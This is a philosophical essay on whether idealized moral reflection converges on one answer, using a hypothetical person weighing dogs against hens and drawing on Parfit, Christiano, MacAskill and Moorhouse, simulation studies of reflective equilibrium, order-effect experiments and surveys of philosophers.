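Perhaps nobody needs to specify the whole idealization in advance. In Christiano's later version, each person in a chain can pass the question to someone very like them who has had more time to think and who lives in the real world under an AI's protection. Each person chooses a successor they can understand, without having to trust someone unfamiliar at the end of the chain.

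Small steps make gross errors easier to catch, but they can still lead to any values. Suppose Mara takes the hen pill in tiny daily doses. Each morning she cares slightly more about hens, and wouldn't mind caring slightly more still. After a year she has given up the dogs and most of her friends. She approved of every dose, though the result would have appalled her when she took the first. Christiano also noticed that someone late in the process who sees that an early step was a mistake may keep quiet, because undoing the step would mean they had never existed.

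Spizzirri's objection to Christiano's related work on training AI in stages is that each approval records only what somebody endorsed, not what they should have endorsed. That is true, but it won't trouble someone who thinks there is no fact about what people should endorse beyond what they do endorse. The slow pill is a problem even for them, because the first Mara's endorsement conflicts with the last Mara's. Yudkowsky could accept handing the world over to a will we can't understand, but he wanted a reason for doing so that we *can* understand. Applied to the chain, this standard would require Mara to look at the whole path before taking the first dose.

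Another response is to accept that the phrase "acceptable procedure" is vague. Like "bald", it may be usable without a sharp boundary. Carlsmith thinks this may be a perfectly good answer. It helps less with hard questions, such as how to weigh dogs against hens, because these may fall near the boundary.

We can still learn from what every plausible procedure would rule out. Carlsmith does not expect many versions of himself, however improved, to devote their lives to making helium or eating bricks. People who disagree about how to vote can also agree to reject a voting system under which they would all lose horribly. We have to judge which procedures are plausible, and we leave out the pill because we already think it a bad way to change one's mind. But this judgment is much less controversial than a ranking of dogs and hens, and we draw a more modest conclusion from it. The worst risk is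 that all the procedures share a prejudice. In 1800, for example, every method considered respectable might have led people to reject interracial marriage.

Mara could also treat her idealized selves as witnesses. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can visit any place and time, watch any life, and replay events with one detail changed. It has endless patience but is not much cleverer than he is. If the ghost said "don't", he would be inclined to listen. When he imagines the ghost going on to copy itself, build new kinds of mind and found a civilization, he trusts its reports less as they become harder to understand.

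If idealized selves are witnesses, then for a realist their testimony is evidence of what is truly worth valuing. For anyone else, it can at least be evidence of what the options are like and which present concerns would survive a closer look. Mara would then use her values to decide which witnesses to trust, and use their testimony to correct her values. This is circular in the same way as reflective equilibrium, and no more vicious, but it gives up the claim that a procedure makes its result right. When credible witnesses disagree, she may have to decide for herself.

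She also has to decide how far to defer to them. Only someone with no firm values yet has nothing to lose by following a procedure. If all good procedures agree, that person gains by following one, and if they don't, no answer is better for that person than another. But Mara may already be sure that she should not abandon the dogs. If a procedure she barely understands would change her mind only because of the order in which she met the arguments, following it would mean giving up something she cares about for no good reason. How much she should risk depends on how likely it is that other procedures would have led her to the same conclusion.

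## Whether reflection leads to one answer

Mara could read the case for the hens in spring and the case for the dogs in autumn, or the other way round. If she would end up with the same values either way, her reflection *converges*. If the order would change where she ends up, her values are *path-dependent*. Even if each person's reflection converges, different people may reach different values. Mara might always end up favoring the dogs, whatever the order, while her brother, who considers the same arguments for just as long, always ends up favoring funding for the opera.

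Agreement does not guarantee truth. People may agree because they have all noticed the same thing, because they share a bias, or because they learned their opinions from one another. They can also disagree for centuries about a question that has an answer, as they did about whether the earth moves.

What divergence would mean therefore depends on the view of values we start from.

| View | If one person could end up in several places | If different people end up in different places |
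|---|---|---|
| Values are read off behaviour | No problem, since what she values now is a fact about her now | No problem |
| Coherence or an informed self makes values right | She has no single answer | No problem, unless the theory claims to give everyone the same values |
| Acting commits every agent to some values (Korsgaard) | She was not committed to any value she could lose without error | The same holds for any value that some of them reject without error |
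| Valuing commits her to what follows from her own values (Street) | She has made a mistake, or her values leave the question open | Expected, since they started with different values |
| Values are independent facts | Some of her routes lead to error, unless the question has no answer | Some people are wrong, with the same exception |
| Good judgment follows no rule | On some routes she judges badly | Some of them judge badly |
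| Commitment creates values | Expected wherever reasons leave the choice open | Expected |

Disagreement among fully rational people would be a bigger problem for Michael Smith's version of the informed self than for other versions, because Smith thinks there are moral truths only if all fully rational people would agree on them.

### Parfit's prediction

In *On What Matters*, Parfit predicted that people would have similar normative beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments, and were free of distorting influences. Realists can accept some disagreement, but Parfit thought that if we had good reason to expect deep conflict even under these conditions, it would be hard to believe that anyone can recognize normative truths.

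Parfit (2017) held that some normative questions have no answer, and that comparisons between very different things are often imprecise. Ideal reasoners might therefore agree that neither dogs nor hens come first.

Parfit also argued that moral philosophers already disagree less than they seem to. In his view, Kantians, consequentialists (who judge by outcomes) and contractualists (who look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject) are "climbing the same mountain" from different sides, because the best versions of their theories imply that the same acts are wrong. Even if he is right, they disagree about *why* the acts are wrong, and this matters more for values than for conduct. For example, two people who agree that they should help a hen have different final values if one wants to help for the hen's sake and the other because kindness to animals makes people kinder to each other.

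The prediction is also hard to test. Nobody has ever reasoned in ideal conditions, and a defender can always suspect that a dissenter is under some distorting influence. To keep the prediction from becoming empty, we would have to identify the distortion without using the disputed belief as evidence of it.

### A long walk from the same place

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more pessimistic about whether people in a much richer future would come to agree on what is good. They think agreement today is weak evidence that they would. People with very different outlooks all value health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of both and must decide what to do with them. People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when, under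 heavy pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

Past moral progress is also weak evidence that reflection leads to one answer. We judge it by modern values, so history was bound to look like movement toward them. Liberal values might have spread by accident or because industrial economies rewarded them, and neither explanation gives us reason to expect further progress.

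MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people have done very little moral reflection so far, so those whose views are close now may disagree widely after much more of it. Similarly, two people who leave the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

How far apart people end up after reflecting depends on whether anything draws them back. Suppose two walkers start beside a tree and take one-metre steps in random directions. After *n* steps they are typically about √(2*n*) metres apart, which is 14 metres after 100 steps and 141 metres after 10,000. Suppose instead that before each step, both walkers first go a tenth of the way back to the tree. They will typically be only about 3 metres apart, however long they walk. If each is drawn to a different tree, they will end up roughly as far apart as the trees.

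Reflection can be pictured as a walk in which each step is a change in what a person values, and a tree may pull the walker towards it. With no tree, where people end up depends on the steps they happen to take along the way. If the same tree pulls everybody, they all end up near the same place. If each person has a different tree, each still ends up near their own tree whatever route they take, but people don't converge with each other. We can't tell these cases apart by watching a few steps. After three steps, walkers who share a tree are typically 2.2 metres apart, and walkers who don't are typically 2.4 metres apart.

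MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would lead people to the same values unless moral realism is true. Two people who both came to believe that only pleasure and suffering matter could still disagree about which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has had yet. They could also reflect in different ways, for example by departing more or less from their first intuitions. If realism is true, people may agree more in their beliefs, but the truth may be so far from what they want that they avoid learning it or fail to act on it.

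The point about open choices is a convincing argument against exact agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse need exact agreement because they think small differences about what is good could make a future lose most of its possible value. Mara needs less agreement, because she and her brother could agree about hens even if they disagreed about the finest experiences.

### Many starts, fewer endings

Freivogel tested how often reflection converges, using the formal model of reflective equilibrium, which trades off fit, simplicity and loyalty to starting judgments. A computer generated 13,000 small networks of arguments, each linking seven sentences and their negations. It then picked two random starting positions for each network, making 26,000 set-ups. Freivogel looked only at full equilibria, the strictest kind.

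| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How many set-ups could reach a full equilibrium? | 13,621 of 26,000 (52%) |
| How many of these could reach only one? | 10,440 of 13,621 (77%) |
| When both starting positions in a network led to a single equilibrium, how often was it the same one? | 648 of 2,444 pairs (27%) |
| How many pairs of positions were compatible at the start? | 7% |
| How many were compatible at the end? | 31% |

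Two positions are compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. Compatibility is weaker than agreement, since two positions can be compatible just because one person has no view where the other does. Of the pairs that began compatible, 83 percent stayed compatible, and 27 percent of the incompatible pairs became compatible. Compared sentence by sentence, the positions became only slightly more alike.

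Freivogel also took 30 networks and tried every possible starting position, 2,186 in each. A median of 870 starting positions per network reached a full equilibrium, and the median number of different equilibria they reached was 22. In this model, that is clearly fewer than critics of reflective equilibrium had suspected, since they expected about as many endpoints as starting points. Yet in all 30 networks, every sentence appeared in some equilibrium and its negation appeared in another, so the model rules out most combinations of views but no single view.

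The 77 percent is the most important figure for someone who thinks an answer is right because reflection leads to it. In the other 23 percent of successful set-ups, the result depended on how the computer broke ties, much as Mara's conclusion might depend on a cup of coffee. A person in that position can reason perfectly by the model's standards and still have no single answer.

The rise in compatibility need not support realism, because a shared method can create agreement even when there is no truth to discover. The sentences in these simulations were placeholders without any content, so none of them was true, yet positions still became more compatible. Freivogel thinks this happens because the model gives weight to simplicity, which narrows the choice of theories. Pairs ended up compatible less often when simplicity counted for less.

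Seven sentences are enough to refute the claim that mutual adjustment must preserve people's initial differences, but not to estimate how often real people would agree. A realistic inquiry can involve more than a hundred sentences, with vastly more possible positions and more chances for ties. But real people start with far more in common than two random positions do, and they can talk to each other. Different weights would also change the figures.

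### Ten people who never meet

In Freivogel's model, a person can consider every sentence from the start. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models people who meet cases one at a time. In this model, a case is a list of yes-or-no answers, and a principle is a typical case plus a limit on how far other cases may differ from it.

Suppose Mara asks whether an animal trusts people, depends on human care, is suffering, and is cheap to help. For a shelter dog, the first three answers are yes and the last is no. She takes the dog as her typical case and helps any animal that differs from it in at most one answer. A caged hen differs in two, because it doesn't trust people and is cheap to help. Her principle excludes the hen, but her intuition is that she should help it. She can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, allow two differences, or change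 her typical case.

If she changes the typical case as little as possible, two options, NYYN and YYYY, cover both the hen and the dog. She then considers a farmed cow with an illness that is expensive to treat (NYYN). She helps the cow under the first option but not under the second. The method does not favour either option, so two people with the same principle and the same intuition could reach different conclusions about the cow.

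Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated communities of ten people who never communicate. When these people started with different principles, they reached nearly ten different equilibria. They reached fewer when they started with the same principle, but diverged more as they had more intuitions, because each clash between an intuition and a principle forces another choice. People who mostly adjusted their limits also reached fewer equilibria, although some tightened the limit until no case qualified. In the most favourable runs, everyone shared a starting principle, an order of cases, a ranking of features and a way of handling conflicts, and had the same number of intuitions. These communities came close to agreement but did not always reach a single equilibrium.

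Two features of the model probably exaggerate the divergence. First, people in it can never take back a verdict. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this rule to guarantee that each person reaches an equilibrium, and they infer that less idealized people would do no better. But the rule also makes early accidents permanent, whereas in reality Mara could change her mind about excluding the cow. Second, they count two equilibria as different even if they differ on only one case.

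Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that communication would bring people's views together faster. Judges, for example, have to follow earlier rulings on the same subject. That would produce agreement, but it might only be on whatever the first judges happened to decide. For a tracking procedure, the later judges' agreement would then add no evidence.

### Agreeing on one thing

Perhaps people with different values need to agree on only a few matters. Rawls hoped for an *overlapping consensus*, in which citizens with different worldviews accept the same basic principles of justice, each for their own reasons. In *Pluralism, Consensus, and Justification*, Lohse (2024) simulated small societies to find out when this is possible. Consensus across a whole society required the worldviews in public debate to support the constitution, while consensus within part of a society required only that none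 of them contradict it.

An earlier, simpler version shows why support might matter. It had four worldviews, twelve everyday moral judgments and one political principle. Someone ended up accepting the principle in 74.5 percent of runs when all four worldviews implied it, and in none when all four were neutral. But the simulated citizens began with no political judgments, so only a worldview could lead them to the principle. Real citizens may value fair trials before they have a worldview that explains why.

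This kind of consensus helps people live together, but it doesn't determine what anyone should value. Each citizen accepts the principle because it follows from their own worldview, but those worldviews still conflict, so at most one can be entirely true. Mara and her brother could accept the same constitution and still give their money to different causes.

### The order of the questions

If reflection makes moral judgments more stable, philosophers' judgments should be more stable than other people's, since reflecting on moral cases is part of their job. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. People were more likely to judge pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley and diverting the trolley alike if they considered the push first. The order affected philosophers about as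 much as the comparison groups. It also affected whether philosophers later endorsed some moral principles, including the doctrine of double effect, according to which using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect.

The philosophers may have answered too quickly. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave a new test to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. More than half of the philosophers were professors who specialized in ethics or claimed competence in it. After each case, half of all participants had to wait at least 15 seconds and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

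Participants judged two trolley cases and two choices between rescue programmes. In one choice, a disease threatened 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Other participants read about the same programmes in terms of how many would die. People usually prefer the safe programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

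The wording and the order influenced the philosophers at least as much as they influenced the other academics. The delay did not reduce the effects, and the effects were no smaller among people who knew the problems, already had a stable opinion on them, or considered themselves experts on them. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed the findings on order.

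A person who sees the two descriptions of the rescue side by side can tell that they describe the same thing and correct herself. The order effect is harder to correct, because it may leave her with a coherent view, with no contradiction to prompt her to reconsider. If she considers the bridge case first, she may conclude that both ways of killing one to save five are wrong. If she considers the switch case first, she may conclude that they differ and adopt a principle to explain why.

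For a realist, such verdicts are therefore somewhat unreliable evidence, since the order of two questions has no bearing on whether killing is wrong. For a constitutive procedure, the order effect is a possible source of path dependence at the first step. But these experiments lasted minutes, and 15 seconds is little time to reflect, so they do not show whether the two groups of philosophers would still differ after a year of thinking about trolley problems.

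### Where philosophers have got to

We can also look at what philosophers believe after many years of reflection. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. They received 931 responses in 2009 and 1,785 in 2020 from the philosophers they had selected. The table gives the share who accepted or leaned towards each view.

| | 2009 | 2020 |
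|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 24% | 31% |
| Deontology (duties and rights can outweigh good outcomes) | 26% | 32% |
| Virtue ethics | 18% | 37% |
| Moral realism | 56% | 62% |
| Moral anti-realism | 28% | 26% |

The increases in the first three rows are weak evidence of a change in opinion, because respondents in 2020 could endorse several theories at once and the two surveys reached different sets of departments. But no theory of right and wrong had majority support in either year, even though these philosophers had read many of the same arguments.

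So most of them believe that there are moral facts but disagree about what the facts are. None of the three theories is secure by Sidgwick's fourth condition, because people who seem equally reliable deny each of them. Parfit replied that systematic ethics without religion is still very young. Constructivists cannot claim a consensus either. When the 2020 survey asked for more detail, about 32 percent favoured naturalist realism, 27 percent non-naturalist realism like Moore's, and 21 percent constructivism.

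Philosophers train each other and hire people whose judgment they respect, which pushes them toward agreement. If they agreed about what to value, that would therefore be only weak evidence that reflection leads to one answer. They disagree despite this pressure, so their disagreement is stronger evidence that it doesn't.

### Before and after discussion

Unlike the surveys, deliberative polls follow people through a few days of reflection. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls, in which a representative sample of people answer questions, read balanced briefings, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts, and then answer the same questions again.

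In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing policy, and on some issues each party's supporters moved towards the other side. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there fell from 79 to 40 percent. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62 to 21 percent.

Robert Luskin and colleagues (2022) examined 21 deliberative polls, covering 2,601 pairings of a discussion group with an issue. They found no strong or regular tendency for group members' views to converge, or for groups to move towards an extreme.

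These polls show that a few days of information and argument can change opinions a great deal, which supports the idea that people's first answers are a poor guide to what they would think on reflection. They provide less evidence about final values. A Democrat who turned against the bonds may have learned that they would cost too much or help too little, and may care about poor children as much as before. To detect a change in values, the organizers would have to ask what people still wanted after agreeing on the facts.

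### Telling the explanations apart

A better experiment would test whether reflection leads people to the same answer. Researchers could recruit people who have thought little about what they owe to animals, give them the same arguments and experiences in different orders, and question them again over several years. They would also need to check each person's factual beliefs, so that they don't mistake a factual error about animals for a difference in values.

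If the order still made a difference after years, constitutive procedures would have a problem, because the same person could have reached either result by reflecting properly. A realist could say that one order works better, but would need a reason for saying which. If the effects of order faded but people with different starting values still disagreed, each person would seem to have her own answer. Street expects this result, which would count against Parfit's prediction and against the claim that agency commits everyone to the same values.

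If everyone came to agree, Parfit's prediction would have passed a serious test, but humans might agree just because they share a nature. Forethought's essay raises the question of whether aliens and AI systems would converge with us, or only humans with one another. If creatures that evolved like Street's lions came to condemn killing cubs through argument alone, that would be much better evidence for independent truths than any number of humans agreeing. Agreement from AI systems that learned from human writing would be weaker evidence, because their starting points depend on ours. Even the lions might agree with us only because they also preferred simple theories, or because sparing cubs had become useful to them. The strongest evidence would be agreement on a value that was neither simple nor useful to those who came to hold it.

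Mara can try a small version of the experiment on herself. She could let her brother choose what she reads next and in what order, and write down beforehand what she expects to conclude. If she keeps returning to the dogs even when other people choose her reading, she has some evidence that they are *her* answer. She would learn less if she returned to them because she refused to reconsider.
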